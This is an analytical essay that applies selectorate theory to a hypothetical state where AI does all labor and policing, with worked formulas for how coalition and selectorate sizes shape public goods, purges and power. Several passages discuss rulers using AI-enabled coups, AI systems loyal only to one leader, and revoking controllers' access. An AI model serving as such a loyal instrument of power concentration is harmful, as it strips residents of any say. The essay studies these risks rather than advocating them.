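# Selectorate theory when most residents fall outside the selectorate

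## Who counts in selectorate theory, and what full automation would change

Selectorate theory is a political science theory about how leaders stay in office. It starts from the observation that every leader, elected or not, has to satisfy some group of people who could remove her. The theory explains her conduct mainly by how many people have a say in choosing the leader and how many of those people she needs on her side. It uses these two numbers to predict how much a government spends on courts and clean water, how much it hands to cronies, and how long its leader is likely to last.

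Bruce Bueno de Mesquita, James D. Morrow, Randolph M. Siverson and Alastair Smith, political scientists at American universities, developed selectorate theory. They set out an early version in *Policy Failure and Political Survival* (1999) and tested it on more than 2,700 leaders who held office between 1816 and 1990. A compact mathematical version followed in *Political Institutions, Policy Choice and the Survival of Leaders* (2002), and their long book, *The Logic of Political Survival*, came out in 2003. Bueno de Mesquita and Smith retold the argument for general readers in *The Dictator's Handbook* (2011).

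All four were writing about states that run on human labor, including soldiers and clerks. A state in which AI did the work and the policing would need far fewer people, possibly only those who control the AI. Would rival groups of these people ever have a reason to offer everyone else a say? Selectorate theory is a natural place to look for an answer, but the answer depends heavily on the theory's terms, which are hard to pin down.

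### Residents, selectorate, winning coalition

Everyone who lives under a leader is a resident, and N is the number of residents. Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues define the selectorate (S) as the residents who have an institutional say in choosing leaders. The winning coalition (W) is the smallest set of selectorate members whose support the incumbent needs to stay in power. Societies have used many tests for admission to the selectorate, and *Authoritarian Survival, Resilience, and the Selectorate Theory* (Gallagher and Hanson 2013), a critique of the theory, lists the typical ones as lineage, special skill or knowledge, wealth, gender and age. Members of the selectorate are also eligible for the rewards that a leader gives her supporters.

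In their popular book *The Dictator's Handbook*, Bueno de Mesquita and Smith distinguish the nominal selectorate, everyone who has a say on paper, from the real selectorate, the people whose choice actually affects who rules. The Foundation for Economic Education's review of the book (2012) gives examples for a democracy, a one-party state and a monarchy.

| | Nominal selectorate | Real selectorate | Winning coalition |
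|---|---|---|---|
| United States | everyone with a vote | almost the same people | about a fifth of the vote, efficiently placed |
| China | all adult citizens | members of the Communist Party | members of the Party's Central Committee |
| Saudi Arabia | the entire royal family | senior princes | the innermost group of princes |

The American fifth is a theoretical minimum that would be enough if the votes fell in exactly the right places. Even so, it comes to tens of millions of people, compared with a few hundred on the Chinese Central Committee. The residents missing from the table are mostly children and foreign nationals in the United States, and nearly the whole population in Saudi Arabia.

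The 2002 model has only one S, which is used in both senses. In the discussion of autocracies, S is the real selectorate, the people whose military rank or party membership lets them aspire to make and break leaders. In the discussion of the institutions leaders would most like to have, which are universal suffrage and rigged elections, S is the entire electorate. Voters belong to S even when elections are rigged because universal suffrage signals that almost anyone could end up in the winning coalition, though the probability is very low. On this reading, a person belongs to S because a leader might one day need him, and the right to vote only signals that possibility.

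### What supporters get, and what everyone else gets

Leaders buy support with two kinds of reward. Private goods go only to people the leader picks, such as a state monopoly, kickbacks, or access to shops that stock foreign goods when ordinary shops are empty. Public goods, such as national security, the rule of law and clean air, reach every resident. Most policies mix the two. A defense contract protects everyone and enriches the contractor, whose gain depends on whether the government took open bids or went to a friend. Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues take another example from the political scientist Robert Bates. Many African governments bought crops at a fixed price, usually below the world price, which hurt every farmer. They then gave cheap loans, seed and fertilizer to the farmers they wanted to reward.

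The size of the winning coalition determines whether a leader does better by offering private rewards or public goods. In one published example, a leader has $1,000, and spending all of it on a public good would be worth $20 to each person in the society. If she needs ten supporters, she can offer them $100 each, which they will prefer to the public good. If she needs a hundred, she can offer only $10 each, and they will prefer the public good. The two options are equally valuable to each supporter when she needs 50, a figure the example does not give. The number of residents who are not supporters does not affect the calculation.

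The loyalty norm keeps a supporter from selling his loyalty to the highest bidder. It is a reluctance to defect that grows as the chance of a place under a new leader falls. Bueno de Mesquita explained the mechanism in Growth Lab's *#DevTalks* (2022), a seminar at Harvard. A challenger can offer supporters enormous rewards for his first day in power, even if he has to rob the palace to provide them. But he cannot credibly promise them anything after that, because once in office he will sort them by affinity, their personal or ideological closeness to him, and drop those with little of it, even if they helped put him there. A defector therefore gives up a steady income for a windfall and an uncertain chance of keeping a place. If there are ten places and twenty eligible people, he has a fair chance. If a hundred thousand people are eligible, he has almost none, so he stays with the incumbent,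 who can pay him less. The theorists use this to explain why autocrats have mass parties and hold mass elections.

Residents outside the selectorate receive only public goods because leaders give private goods in exchange for support, and these residents can neither help keep a leader in office nor help a rival remove her. The leader cannot supply clean air to her coalition and withhold it from the people next door, but she chooses how much to provide with her coalition in mind. Members of the selectorate who are outside the current coalition also receive only public goods. Their only advantage over the disenfranchised is that a later leader might need their support.

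Money can also reach outsiders if the leader chooses to spend it on them. A leader who has paid her coalition enough keeps whatever is left, and Bueno de Mesquita remarked in the Growth Lab talk that she may spend it on civic-minded projects or put it in a Swiss bank account. Outsiders can therefore do well under a generous ruler, but that generosity depends on the ruler herself. No incentive in the theory makes it likely or obliges her successor to continue it.

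Gallagher and Hanson point out that, in the core model of the 2003 book, outsiders can put pressure on the leader only by working less when the tax rate gets too high, which lowers the leader's revenue. They cannot revolt because the core model does not include revolutions. Bueno de Mesquita and Smith later added them in *Political Survival and Endogenous Institutional Change*.

### The premise of full automation

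Leaders need other people largely because ruling takes labor. People have to grow the food, collect the taxes, keep the files, and stand armed in the street when a crowd comes. If AI systems did all of this, the people who mattered would be the AI controllers, meaning those who can actually direct the systems. They might be engineers, executives, army officers or ministers, but a title alone doesn't make someone a controller. For example, a minister who signs orders is not a controller if the systems would carry them out just as well without his signature.

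The premise is that a ruler needs support only from the people who control the AI systems, and that the systems obey. This is a limiting case that the selectorate theorists did not write about, so what follows is an inference from their definitions.

Suppose 500 of a country's ten million residents can direct the AI, and a ruler needs the support of any 200 of them. Then N is ten million, S is 500 and W is 200, and the other 9,999,500 residents are outsiders. These proportions are closer to a monarchy's than to a one-party dictatorship's, because the coalition is tiny and the pool it is drawn from is not much larger. A controller who defects has a 40% chance of a place in the next ruler's coalition, so the loyalty norm is weak and the ruler has to pay her controllers well. She does not have to pay anybody else, and with only 200 people to satisfy, private goods will usually be cheaper than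 public goods.

The outsiders also lose their influence over revenue. If machines produce the income that the ruler spends, she loses no revenue when a resident stops working. She might still provide public goods, since controllers breathe the same air as everyone else and may want it clean. But how much she provides would depend on the controllers' own demand, and they can privately buy many things, such as schooling or physical safety, that most people get from the state or not at all.

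Selectorate theory also requires more than one controller. If one person could direct every system alone, he would need no supporters, W would be zero, and the theory would have nothing to explain. Rivalry requires at least two controllers or, more plausibly, at least two factions, meaning groups of controllers who act together against another group.

The theory fits this case imperfectly. In the 2002 model every member of the selectorate has equal weight, whereas a controller who can switch off a whole network surely counts for more than fifty who can each instruct a small part of it. The model also defines the members of S as people with an institutional say, but a controller's say may rest on a password. In *Power Tool or Dull Blade?*, Gallagher and Hanson doubt that the selectorate and the winning coalition are useful concepts in regimes whose formal rules for changing leaders are absent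 or inconsequential. An autocracy run by AI could easily be such a regime. One could still ask whom the ruler has to reward, but any figure for S or W would be a guess, and one change to the access rights could make it wrong overnight.

### A vote on paper

Under this premise, all ten million residents could still vote in regular elections. For most of its history, the Soviet Union held elections in which adults voted for or against a candidate the Communist Party had already chosen. Those voters were in the nominal selectorate but had no influence on who ruled.

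Whether voters belong to the real selectorate depends on what happens when the vote goes against the ruler. In a state that runs on human labor, a ruler who loses and refuses to leave must get soldiers, police and tax officials to keep obeying her, and some of them will have voted for her opponent. In an automated state, she needs only the controllers. If enough of them enforce the result, the voters did help choose their leader, and they belong to the real selectorate for as long as the controllers keep doing so. If the controllers can ignore the result without consequences for themselves, the voters are outside the real selectorate despite having the vote. Countries of either kind could have the same constitution and turnout, so counting the people with voting rights would reveal very little about an automated state.

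### Three ways to give people a say

A proposal to "give residents a say" might enlarge the nominal selectorate, the real selectorate or the winning coalition. These groups are easy to confuse because a single law can enlarge all three in a working democracy. When such a country gives women the vote, the new voters get ballots, officials count those ballots honestly, and candidates need more votes to win. In the automated state, a law can enlarge one group without enlarging the others.

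Enlarging the nominal selectorate only gives more people ballots. In the country of ten million, the ruler would still need 200 of the same 500 people. In an ordinary autocracy, even this might make supporters more loyal if it came with that faint chance of promotion for everyone. That effect disappears where a ruler needs only people who can direct AI systems and voters have no way to become one of them.

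Enlarging the real selectorate means adding people whom a ruler could come to need. Suppose the ruler trains another 4,500 residents to direct the systems and gives them access, but still needs only 200 supporters. The real selectorate grows from 500 to 5,000, and a defector's chance of a place under the next ruler drops from two in five to one in twenty-five. The original 500 are now easy to replace, so they have much more reason to stay loyal. The newcomers gain a small chance of future privilege, while the other 9,995,000 residents gain no say.

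Enlarging the winning coalition means increasing the number of people whose support the ruler needs. This can happen entirely among the controllers. If they rebuilt the systems so that a ruler needed 250 of the 500 controllers instead of 200, she would have fifty more people to reward and a slightly stronger reason to provide public goods, which outsiders would share without joining the coalition. Bringing outsiders into the coalition is a much larger step. Since W is part of S, a coalition of a million people requires a selectorate of at least a million, so the real selectorate has to grow too. One way to do this would be to have AI systems that take orders only from the winner of a fair election and that no group of controllers can alter on its own.

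Whether rival factions of AI controllers would give other residents a say depends on which group they would be enlarging. A faction could have good reasons to let more residents vote, and perhaps some reason to allow more people to direct the AI systems, but no reason to make the ruler depend on the support of several million residents.

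## The formal model and what it gives to outsiders

The $1,000 example shows which kind of reward a leader chooses, but not how much of the money she has to spend. If she can keep ten people loyal for $10 each, she has no reason to pay them $100 each. The amount she has to pay depends on what a rival could offer them.

*Formal Models of Nondemocratic Politics* (Gehlbach, Sonin and Svolik 2016) reduces this rivalry to a single period in which leaders hand out only private goods. Suppose the ten supporters come from a selectorate of a hundred. A challenger can promise $100 to each of the ten if they bring him to power. But once in office he will pick a new coalition from the whole hundred, so each defector has a one in ten chance of being paid. The promise is therefore worth $10 to a supporter. The leader matches that, spending $100 in total and keeping $900. In general, she pays each supporter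 R/S, where R is the government's revenue, and keeps R(1 − W/S). If the selectorate had a thousand members, the same ten people would stay for $1 each.

Putting the public good back into the example changes the challenger's offer. In *Institutions, Incentives, and Power*, a set of lecture slides from the University of Chicago, politicians can either buy a public good at a fixed price or go without it. The challenger does not know who will end up in his coalition, so he promises the public good whenever it is worth more than its price to the selectorate as a whole. The leader knows whom she has to please, so she provides it only if it is worth more than its price to her coalition. In the $1,000 example, where each person values the public good at $20, it is worth $2,000 to the selectorate of a hundred and $200 to the ten supporters. The challenger therefore promises it, but the leader beats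 him by giving each supporter $20 in cash. Because he loses, outsiders get nothing.

### One round of the 2002 model

The model that Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues published in 2002 repeats this contest indefinitely. In each round, the leader first names her coalition and announces how much revenue she will spend on public goods and how much on private goods for its members. She keeps the rest. The challenger sees her offer, names his own coalition and makes a counteroffer from the same revenue. All members of the selectorate then choose between the two simultaneously. The challenger takes over only if fewer than W members of the leader's coalition stay with her and at least W members of his own coalition back him. The winner carries out his or her offer.

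If the challenger wins, everyone learns his affinities, which nobody knew when they had to choose. From the next round on, he fills his coalition with the W people he is closest to.

The leader does best to choose the W members of the selectorate with the greatest affinity for her, since they are the cheapest to keep. The challenger needs to win over only one of them. He targets the one least attached to her and fills the rest of his coalition with people outside hers, who currently receive no private goods and have little to lose. He offers to spend the entire revenue. The leader stays in office if the targeted supporter stays with her, so the challenger's offer determines how much she has to spend, and she spends no more than that. In equilibrium she always keeps this supporter, and the challenger never takes office.

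### The condition for survival

The loyalty norm in the model comes from the rounds after the first. All orderings of the challenger's affinities are equally likely, so each member of the selectorate has the same chance, W/S, of turning out to be among the challenger's W favorites. A defector who is not among them receives only public goods.

The challenger cannot get around this by making promises. Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues look for equilibria in which people's choices depend only on the current situation, not on earlier rounds. A new leader therefore suffers no penalty for dropping the people who put him in power, and everyone can see this in advance. He will also spend exactly what his predecessor spent, because he faces the same W and S.

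Let m be the leader's spending per round. Write v(m) for the value of that spending to a member of the coalition, who gets public and private goods, and u(m) for its value to everyone else, who gets only the public goods. The discount factor d, a number between 0 and 1, is the weight people give to the next round compared with the present one. If affinities are too small to matter, the leader survives when

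v(m) / (1 − d) ≥ v(R) + [d / (1 − d)] × [(W/S) × v(m) + (1 − W/S) × u(m)]

The left side is the value of staying with the incumbent forever. The right side is the value of defecting, which brings one round in which the challenger spends everything and then endless rounds in which the defector has a W/S chance of being in the new coalition. With d = 0.9, the left side is worth ten rounds of loyalty, and the right side is worth the challenger's first round plus nine rounds with a W/S chance of being included.

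The number of residents, N, does not appear in this condition, so a leader with a given W, S and revenue would spend the same amount however many residents the country had.

### A worked example

Calculating figures from the condition requires specifying how much people value each kind of good. The example below is not from the literature, but its components are. Bueno de Mesquita and Smith use a utility function in which g units of public goods and z dollars of private goods are worth √g + √z to a supporter. The square roots mean that each extra unit adds less than the one before. A unit of the public good costs p, and giving each of the W supporters a dollar of private goods costs W dollars, so private goods cost more when the coalition is larger.

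With this function, a leader who spends her money efficiently puts the fraction f = W/(W + p) into public goods. An outsider then gets exactly f times as much value from her spending as a supporter does. Substituting this into the survival condition gives the share of revenue she has to spend:

m/R = [(1 − d) / (1 − d × (W/S + (1 − W/S) × f))]²

Take p = $1,000, d = 0.9 and a revenue of $1 billion.

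| W | S | Total spending | Spending on public goods | Private goods per supporter |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 100 | $12.3 million (1.2%) | $122,000 (0.012%) | $1.2 million |
| 10 | 1,000 | $10.4 million (1.04%) | $103,000 (0.010%) | $1.0 million |
| 500,000 | 1,000,000 | $982 million (98%) | $980 million (98%) | $4 |

The top row shows why the leader can spend so little. Her spending is worth 1,114 per round to a supporter, or about 11,140 over all future rounds. A supporter who defects gets a windfall worth 10,050 from the challenger and can expect about 1,090 more from all later rounds combined, so the two offers are about equal. The leader's secure benefits can match the challenger's one enormous payment because value rises with the square root of the payment, so a payment 81 times as large is only nine times as valuable.

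The percentages depend heavily on how patient people are. If d were 0.5 instead of 0.9, the leader in the top row would have to spend 28% of revenue, because her supporters would care less about their future places. Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues find the same effect in general and remark that patience is not a virtue in their theory. The 1.2% is therefore not a forecast for any actual dictatorship. The comparison between rows is more robust. At d = 0.5, enlarging the selectorate from 100 to 1,000 still lowers spending on public goods, from 0.28% of revenue to 0.25%.

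### What outsiders gain from W and lose from S

Outsiders receive only public goods, and enlarging S while W stays small leaves them slightly worse off. Public goods fall by about 16% between the first two rows of the table, although ten times as many people now have a say in choosing the leader. The leader can pay a more replaceable coalition less, and she cuts public goods along with private ones. The loss to outsiders is small in absolute terms because they were getting almost nothing to begin with. It also levels off quickly. If all ten million residents had an equal chance of joining the coalition of ten, public goods would fall only a little further, to about $101,000. Newcomers to the selectorate receive the same reduced public goods as everyone else unless the leader falls.

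A larger W helps outsiders by shifting the leader's spending toward public goods, as in the $1,000 example, and by raising her total spending. She spends more because a defector has a better chance of a place under the next leader and loses less if he misses out. Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues prove both effects for a broad family of utility functions, so neither effect depends on the square roots.

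We can apply the same formula, with p and d as before, to the automated country, where the ruler needs 200 of the 500 AI controllers. This application is an inference from the model. She would spend 3.3% of revenue to stay in power and 0.55% on public goods. Training another 4,500 controllers while still needing only 200 would cut public goods spending to 0.25%, so outsiders would lose more than half of their public goods. If she instead needed 250 of the original 500 people, spending on public goods would rise to 0.95%, a gain of about 70% for outsiders.

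Rivalry alone does little for outsiders here. The challenger in the top row of the table offers to spend all $1 billion, including about $10 million on public goods, 81 times what the leader provides. If he somehow won, outsiders would do very well for one round, but he would then face the same incentives as his predecessor and cut spending to her level. He offers public goods only because his own ten supporters value them a little.

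### When the ruler needs more than half of the selectorate

These results hold only if W is no more than about half of S. Above that point, the leader no longer needs to keep W supporters. She can survive by preventing the challenger from gathering W supporters of his own, and for that she needs only S − W + 1. Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues call this the blocking equilibrium. The effects of W and S are reversed in this equilibrium, so a higher W means fewer public goods.

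This would matter a great deal for the 500 controllers, though that is again an inference. If they required any ruler to have the support of 400 of them, the incumbent could block every challenger with 101 loyal controllers, so the rule would be a weaker safeguard than it sounds. In the worked example, spending on public goods would drop from 0.95% of revenue, when the ruler needed 250 supporters, to 0.05%.

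The blocking equilibrium depends on the removal rule, under which a leader stays until someone else has assembled a coalition of size W. If she lost office as soon as her own support fell below W, she could not survive by blocking. Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues find that under such a rule leaders would tend to recruit more supporters than they need, and the usual effects of W and S would largely return. For a state run by AI, it therefore matters whether the systems stop obeying a ruler when she loses her supporters or keep obeying her until someone else has assembled a coalition of size W.

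### Assumptions behind the result

Several simplifying assumptions matter more for a few hundred AI controllers than for a large electorate.

Selectorate theory's formal model counts every member of the selectorate equally toward W. Gehlbach and colleagues describe a different model, published in 2008 by the economist Daron Acemoglu and co-authors, in which members have unequal power and any group can expel the rest if it is stronger. If four people have power 3, 4, 5 and 10, the three weaker ones together outweigh the strongest and expel him. They then stop, because if two of them expelled the third, the stronger of the pair could expel the weaker. Who rules in this case depends on how power is distributed, which a head count would not reveal.

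Gehlbach and colleagues point out that selectorate theory takes the sizes of the coalition (W) and the selectorate as given. Neither the leader nor the challenger can change the rules after winning. A ruler who could change access rights at will would violate this assumption, and her supporters could not count on being needed next year.

The leader has an advantage because the challenger's affinities are unknown, so nobody knows whom he will keep. Five hundred controllers who have worked together for years might have a fairly good idea. The challenger's friends would then have no reason to fear exclusion, and everyone else would be sure of being excluded. The leader could respond by filling her coalition with people the challenger dislikes, so better information would not necessarily force her to spend more.

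A challenger who could bind himself to keep his original backers would be a much greater threat. The W/S discount would disappear, and the leader would have to spend her entire revenue to match him. With W = 10, outsiders would then get about 1% of revenue in public goods instead of 0.012%. AI systems that no one could reprogram might make such promises enforceable, but this is an inference, and an incumbent would have every reason to prevent such enforcement.

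In *Political Life Cycles*, a later version of the theory by Melnick, Smith and Bueno de Mesquita (2023), a leader gradually learns which supporters she does not like or trust, and replaces them as she does. Suppose she will eventually want to drop half of a new coalition, and she identifies a fifth of these people each year. A supporter's risk of losing his place is then 10% in the first year and about 2% after ten years. As supporters become safer, they value their places more and accept less, so the leader spends less on them and on public goods. Melnick and colleagues expect outsiders to do best under a new leader and then slowly worse, although the effect is smaller than that of coalition size. By extrapolation from their model, a ruler whose AI systems watched her controllers closely might learn all she needed within weeks, so the good period for outsiders would be short.

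Affinity can also remove the need for rewards. The 2002 paper assumes that affinities are small, but its appendix shows that if they are very large, a leader can keep her coalition while providing no goods of either kind. Outsiders would then get nothing from the competition for office. A ruler whose controllers shared her ideology or belonged to her family could be close to this case.

The model's leader wants to stay in office and keep as much unspent revenue as possible. In the top row of the table, she keeps $988 million out of $1 billion. The small amounts in the table are the least she must provide to keep her rivals from replacing her. A ruler who cared about the other residents could spend most of the $988 million on schools and hospitals without endangering her position, and they would live almost as well as the residents of a country where the leader needs half a million supporters.

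*Public goods that reach everyone.* The most encouraging row of the table, in which 98% of revenue goes to public goods, assumes that a leader with a large coalition can provide only goods for individuals and goods for all. In *Selectorate theory, the democratic peace, and public goods provision*, Arena and Nicoletti (2014) argue that the prediction that more inclusive governments will rely on public goods depends on peculiar modeling choices that the theory's core assumptions do not justify. They argue that such governments may be more likely to provide club goods, which benefit a whole group and exclude everyone else, as a good hospital would if it admitted only members of the ruling party. If club goods were cheap enough, a leader who needed half a million people could look after them well and still leave the other residents with very little, so a larger W would do much less for anyone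 who remained outside the coalition.

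## Who would gain from enlarging the selectorate

The survival condition takes W and S as given. In the same 2002 paper, Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues also work out how each group in a country would change the two numbers if it could do so alone. As long as W is no more than about half of S, they derive these preferences:

| Group | Winning coalition (W) | Selectorate (S) |
|---|---|---|
| Leader | small | large |
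| Coalition members | very small or large | small |
| Selectorate members outside the coalition | large | small |
| Residents without a say | large | small |

Only the leader wants a large selectorate (S). If S grows while the winning coalition (W) stays the same size, the leader would cut public goods, leaving even the residents who gained a say worse off. These residents want a larger W, and they need a larger S only because W cannot exceed S.

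### Universal suffrage with rigged elections

A leader who could write her own constitution would let everyone vote and then control the result. *Political Competition and Economic Growth* (Bueno de Mesquita, Morrow and colleagues 2001) gives two examples. Almost any Soviet citizen had a tiny chance of rising to prominence, so nearly the whole electorate belonged to the selectorate and the ruling elite could replace any disloyal supporter. Iraq under Saddam Hussein had universal adult suffrage, but he depended on the Republican Guard and his own kinsmen. At the other extreme, 197 barons and the pope chose the successor to Richard I of England in 1199. A king with so few people to choose from could not easily replace a baron.

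A leader can also combine a large selectorate with a small coalition without any fraud. In many Indian constituencies, according to Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues, a local patron can deliver a bloc of votes, so the prime minister has to satisfy the patrons, who are far fewer than the voters. The researchers describe Chicago under Mayor Daley in the same way.

Dictators may also hold sham elections to project strength and discourage mass protest, according to Egorov and Sonin's survey of research on dictatorships, *The Political Economics of Non-democracy* (2026). This explanation works even if no voter could ever replace a supporter, so it could apply to an automated state in which the loyalty effect had disappeared. But Higashijima argues in *The Dictator's Dilemma at the Ballot Box* that heavy manipulation deprives a dictator of some of the benefits of holding an election, while too much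 transparency makes it hard to win big. A dictator who misjudges the balance may face protests, a coup or an opposition victory. The 2002 model leaves out these drawbacks, so it makes universal suffrage look more attractive to leaders than it is.

Leaders, too, sometimes want a larger coalition. *Institutional Change as a Response to Unrealized Threats* (Bueno de Mesquita and Smith 2022) predicts that a leader will enlarge her coalition when people believe she is dying. Her supporters can no longer count on years of rewards, so she looks for support elsewhere, and most of the burden of the larger coalition falls on her successor.

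### The turning point for coalition members

Coalition members always lose when S grows, because the leader can spend less on them. A larger W dilutes each member's private goods, but it also improves a defector's chance of a place in the next leader's coalition, which forces the incumbent to spend more. The dilution outweighs the extra spending when the coalition is small, but not when it is large.

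The worked example from the previous section shows the turning point. The table uses the same assumptions, with S set at 2,000, and gives values per round.

| W | Value to a coalition member | Value to an outsider | Revenue the leader keeps |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 1,019 | 10 | 99.0% |
| 100 | 378 | 34 | 98.7% |
| 330 | 302 | 75 | 97.7% |
| 1,000 | 435 | 218 | 90.5% |

Dividing a value by the square root of revenue gives a figure that holds for any revenue. For coalition members, the figure is about 0.032 at W = 10, 0.012 at W = 100 and 0.014 at W = 1,000. It is lowest near W = 330, though this position depends on the assumptions. Bueno de Mesquita and Smith put the lowest point at 377 in a simulation with different assumptions.

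Members of a coalition of ten would resist any expansion shown in the table, since even at W = 1,000 they would lose more than half of what they have. Members of a coalition of 330 would gain from a change in either direction, provided they kept their places. Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues use this pattern to explain why monarchies sometimes open up. At first the king and his court both want to keep the court small. If it grows past the turning point, the courtiers begin to want further expansion because it would make the king work harder for them, but the king still wants a smaller court.

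Mid-sized coalitions are therefore unstable. Bueno de Mesquita and Smith argue that members of these coalitions may support either a purge or a more democratic system. *Coups* (2025), an extension of selectorate theory, lists three conditions that make a coup likely, one of which is a coalition close to the size at which its members receive the least.

### Why members resist purges

A purge that shrinks the coalition benefits the leader and the members who survive it. But a member has to decide whether to support the purge before he knows if he will survive it.

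Suppose a leader wants to cut her coalition from 100 to 50 in the example above. A survivor's value would rise from 378 to 490, and a purged member's would fall to 23. If each member has an even chance of surviving, his expected value is about 257, well below the 378 he has now. He should support the purge only if his chance of keeping his place is at least 76%.

In *Political Survival and Endogenous Institutional Change*, Bueno de Mesquita and Smith compare two versions of this problem. If each coalition member knows exactly how the leader ranks him, the lowest-ranked member will defect as soon as he suspects a purge. If members know only that they are in the coalition, nearly all of them have reason to fear a purge, and on average they oppose it. The leader has an incentive to tell each member that he is a favorite, so none can believe her. She therefore has to carry out the purge before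 they can react.

Their example is Saddam Hussein, who became president of Iraq on July 16, 1979. Six days later he called the country's leading officials to a meeting at the headquarters of the ruling Baath party and had it filmed. He announced that he had discovered a plot, which most people now believe he invented, and named 68 supposed conspirators one by one. As the men understood what was happening, those he named became more reluctant to leave, and armed guards had to escort them out. The regime later executed 22 of the men he had named. Those who remained cheered for him once they realized they were safe.

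Extrapolating from this case, an AI ruler's purge could be much quicker. If she could cancel a hundred controllers' access at once, they would have no chance to defect and she would need no guards. But if she needed other controllers' consent, those who feared being next could refuse. The controllers' safety would then depend more on who could revoke access than on any promise from the ruler.

### What AI controllers would want

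The table below uses the same formula, revenue, price and discount factor as before to calculate each group's position in the automated country, where the ruler needs the support of 200 of 500 AI controllers. The last row is the mass coalition from the previous section. Applying the model to AI controllers is again an inference.

| Rule | Revenue the ruler keeps | Value to a coalition member | Value to an outsider |
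|---|---|---|---|
| 200 of 500 controllers | 96.7% | 445 | 74 |
| 200 of 5,000 controllers | 98.5% | 299 | 50 |
| 250 of 500 controllers | 95.3% | 486 | 97 |
| 500,000 of 1 million residents | 1.8% | 992 | 990 |

Training 4,500 more controllers would save the ruler about $18 million a round and cut each coalition member's rewards by a third. The 300 original controllers outside the coalition would get fewer public goods and have a smaller chance of a later place in it. Even the newcomers would be worse off, because a 4% chance of a place under a new ruler would be worth about 10 per round to them, less than the 24 they would lose in public goods. They would gain overall only if they received a windfall during the takeover itself. No takeover happens in the model, but Egorov and Sonin cite an estimate that coups removed 205 of 303 authoritarian rulers between 1945 and 2002.

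Raising the required coalition from 200 controllers to 250 would help everyone except the ruler. With 500 controllers, coalition members do worst when the coalition's size, W, is about 140, so members of a coalition of 200 would gain from expanding it. Expansion would also be much safer for them than a purge, which would have to cut the coalition to about 64 to give those who remained the same gain, and two-thirds of the members would lose their places.

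More surprisingly, the last row shows that the controllers in the ruler's coalition would more than double the value of their rewards if she depended on half a million residents. They would lose nearly all their private goods, but the ruler, who had been keeping 96.7% of revenue, would have to spend almost all of it, mostly on public goods that the controllers would also enjoy. Controllers could therefore have a reason to make the ruler depend on a very large number of residents, even if they did not care about those residents.

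This reason holds only while public goods are cheap compared with private ones. If a unit of the public good cost $7,000 instead of $1,000, the controllers would do slightly better in the coalition of 200. They would also lose interest in a mass coalition if they could buy their own security, clean air and medical care, since public goods would then be worth less to them. And if the ruler needed only ten controllers, they would lose more than they gained from a mass coalition, even at $1,000 a unit.

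The ruler would oppose the change because her share of the revenue would fall from nearly all of it to less than 2%. A faction that was out of power, or about to lose it, might have other reasons to bring outsiders into the selectorate, depending on what it expected from its rivals.

### Whether a resident could replace an AI controller

Enlarging the selectorate makes supporters more loyal only if the newcomers could take their places. The 2002 model guarantees this by giving every member equal weight, which is a tolerable approximation in a party dictatorship. A party official who replaces an experienced minister may run the ministry badly, but people will obey him because he holds the office.

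For AI controllers, much depends on how they control the systems. The following cases are inferences from the model.

If a controller's power rests on a credential, such as a password, an administrator may be able to replace him within minutes by cancelling it and issuing another to almost anyone. But if he alone holds a secret key that the systems require, and nobody can issue a new one, adding a million residents to the selectorate would not make him easier to replace, and a ruler who needed the key would still have to keep him satisfied.

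Hardware is harder to transfer than a password. Someone who occupies a data center and can cut its power has influence for as long as nobody can remove him. A resident who got into the building could do the same, so the occupant's position depends on whom the guards obey. In an automated state, the guards would probably be machines that someone else commands.

Command rights are permissions that the systems recognize, such as an account's authority to direct police robots. Someone could give a resident these rights in a moment by adding him to the list of authorized users, and could remove them just as quickly. The people who can edit the list would be hard to replace. If only 20 of the 500 controllers could edit it, the real selectorate might be closer to 20 than to 500, and the other 480 would have little more security than the residents they commanded.

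Skill can also protect a supporter. In a model by Liu and co-authors, dictators have to tolerate threatening lieutenants because they are good at getting the regime through crises. Meanwhile, the lieutenants build their own power bases, which can lead to purges, coups or civil war. An engineer who was the only person able to restore the systems after a failure would be in a similar position. Egorov and Sonin describe the opposite solution, in which dictators choose loyal but incompetent subordinates because competent ones are more likely to betray them. If AI systems supplied the competence, rulers could choose people for loyalty alone while sacrificing much less competence.

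Payment may not be enough to control a supporter who is hard to replace. In *Credible power sharing and the longevity of authoritarian rule*, Magaloni (2008) argues, against selectorate theory, that a dictator cannot simply buy off sufficiently powerful rivals with private transfers on the spot. She finds a similar problem with seats in a legislature, because once a rival has taken a seat and given up his plans to rebel, the dictator can ignore his demands or remove him. A controller who surrendered his secret key in return for a seat on a governing council would face the same risk, so he would be wise to keep the key.

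Residents would also have to compete with machines to serve as substitutes. Forethought's *AI-Enabled Coups* (2025) warns that military and government leaders could replace human personnel entirely with AI systems loyal only to them. A ruler who could replace her controllers this way would have the advantage of a large selectorate without giving any resident a say, since any controller could lose his place. She might not need controllers at all, in which case W would fall as well.

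Residents could replace controllers mainly in jobs that required a human but no rare skill or secret. A law might create such jobs by requiring 200 people to approve every use of armed robots and letting the ruler choose them from ten million residents. This would be close to her ideal arrangement, though it would sound democratic because anyone could be chosen. In the worked example, she would spend 0.23% of revenue on public goods, compared with 0.55% when she needed 200 of the 500 controllers.

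### When AI systems obey only a supermajority

Outsiders' interest in the size of the selectorate reverses when W is greater than (S + 1)/2. The leader can then survive with S − W + 1 supporters, which is enough to deny the challenger a winning coalition. Adding people to the selectorate increases this number, so she has to satisfy a larger group and provide more public goods. She now wants a small selectorate, while her supporters and the outsiders want a large one.

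Suppose AI systems accept a new ruler only if 400 controllers support him, and keep obeying the old one until then. The figures below are calculated from the blocking and holding conditions in the 2002 paper, with the usual values for the other quantities.

| Controllers (S) | Required for a new ruler (W) | Supporters the incumbent needs | Revenue spent on public goods |
|---|---|---|---|
| 500 | 400 | 101 | 0.05% |
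| 600 | 400 | 201 | 0.27% |
| 800 | 400 | 400 | 1.6% |
| 5,000 | 400 | 400 | 0.60% |

Adding 100 controllers to the original 500 multiplies public goods spending by about five. The gains continue until there are about 800 controllers, when 400 is no longer a supermajority. After that, each new controller slightly reduces what outsiders receive because of the ordinary loyalty effect.

If the rule instead required 80% of controllers, enlarging the selectorate from 500 to 5,000 would raise W from 400 to 4,000 and the number of supporters the ruler needed from 101 to 1,001. Public goods would rise from 0.05% of revenue to about 1.5%. Whether the rule specifies a number or a percentage could therefore matter a great deal to people without access to the systems.

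The ruler would have good reason to resist the enlargement or to control who joined. If she could choose the 100 newcomers in the second row, and they would support her without reward, she would again have to pay only 101 people. Outsiders gain only if the newcomers might support someone else.

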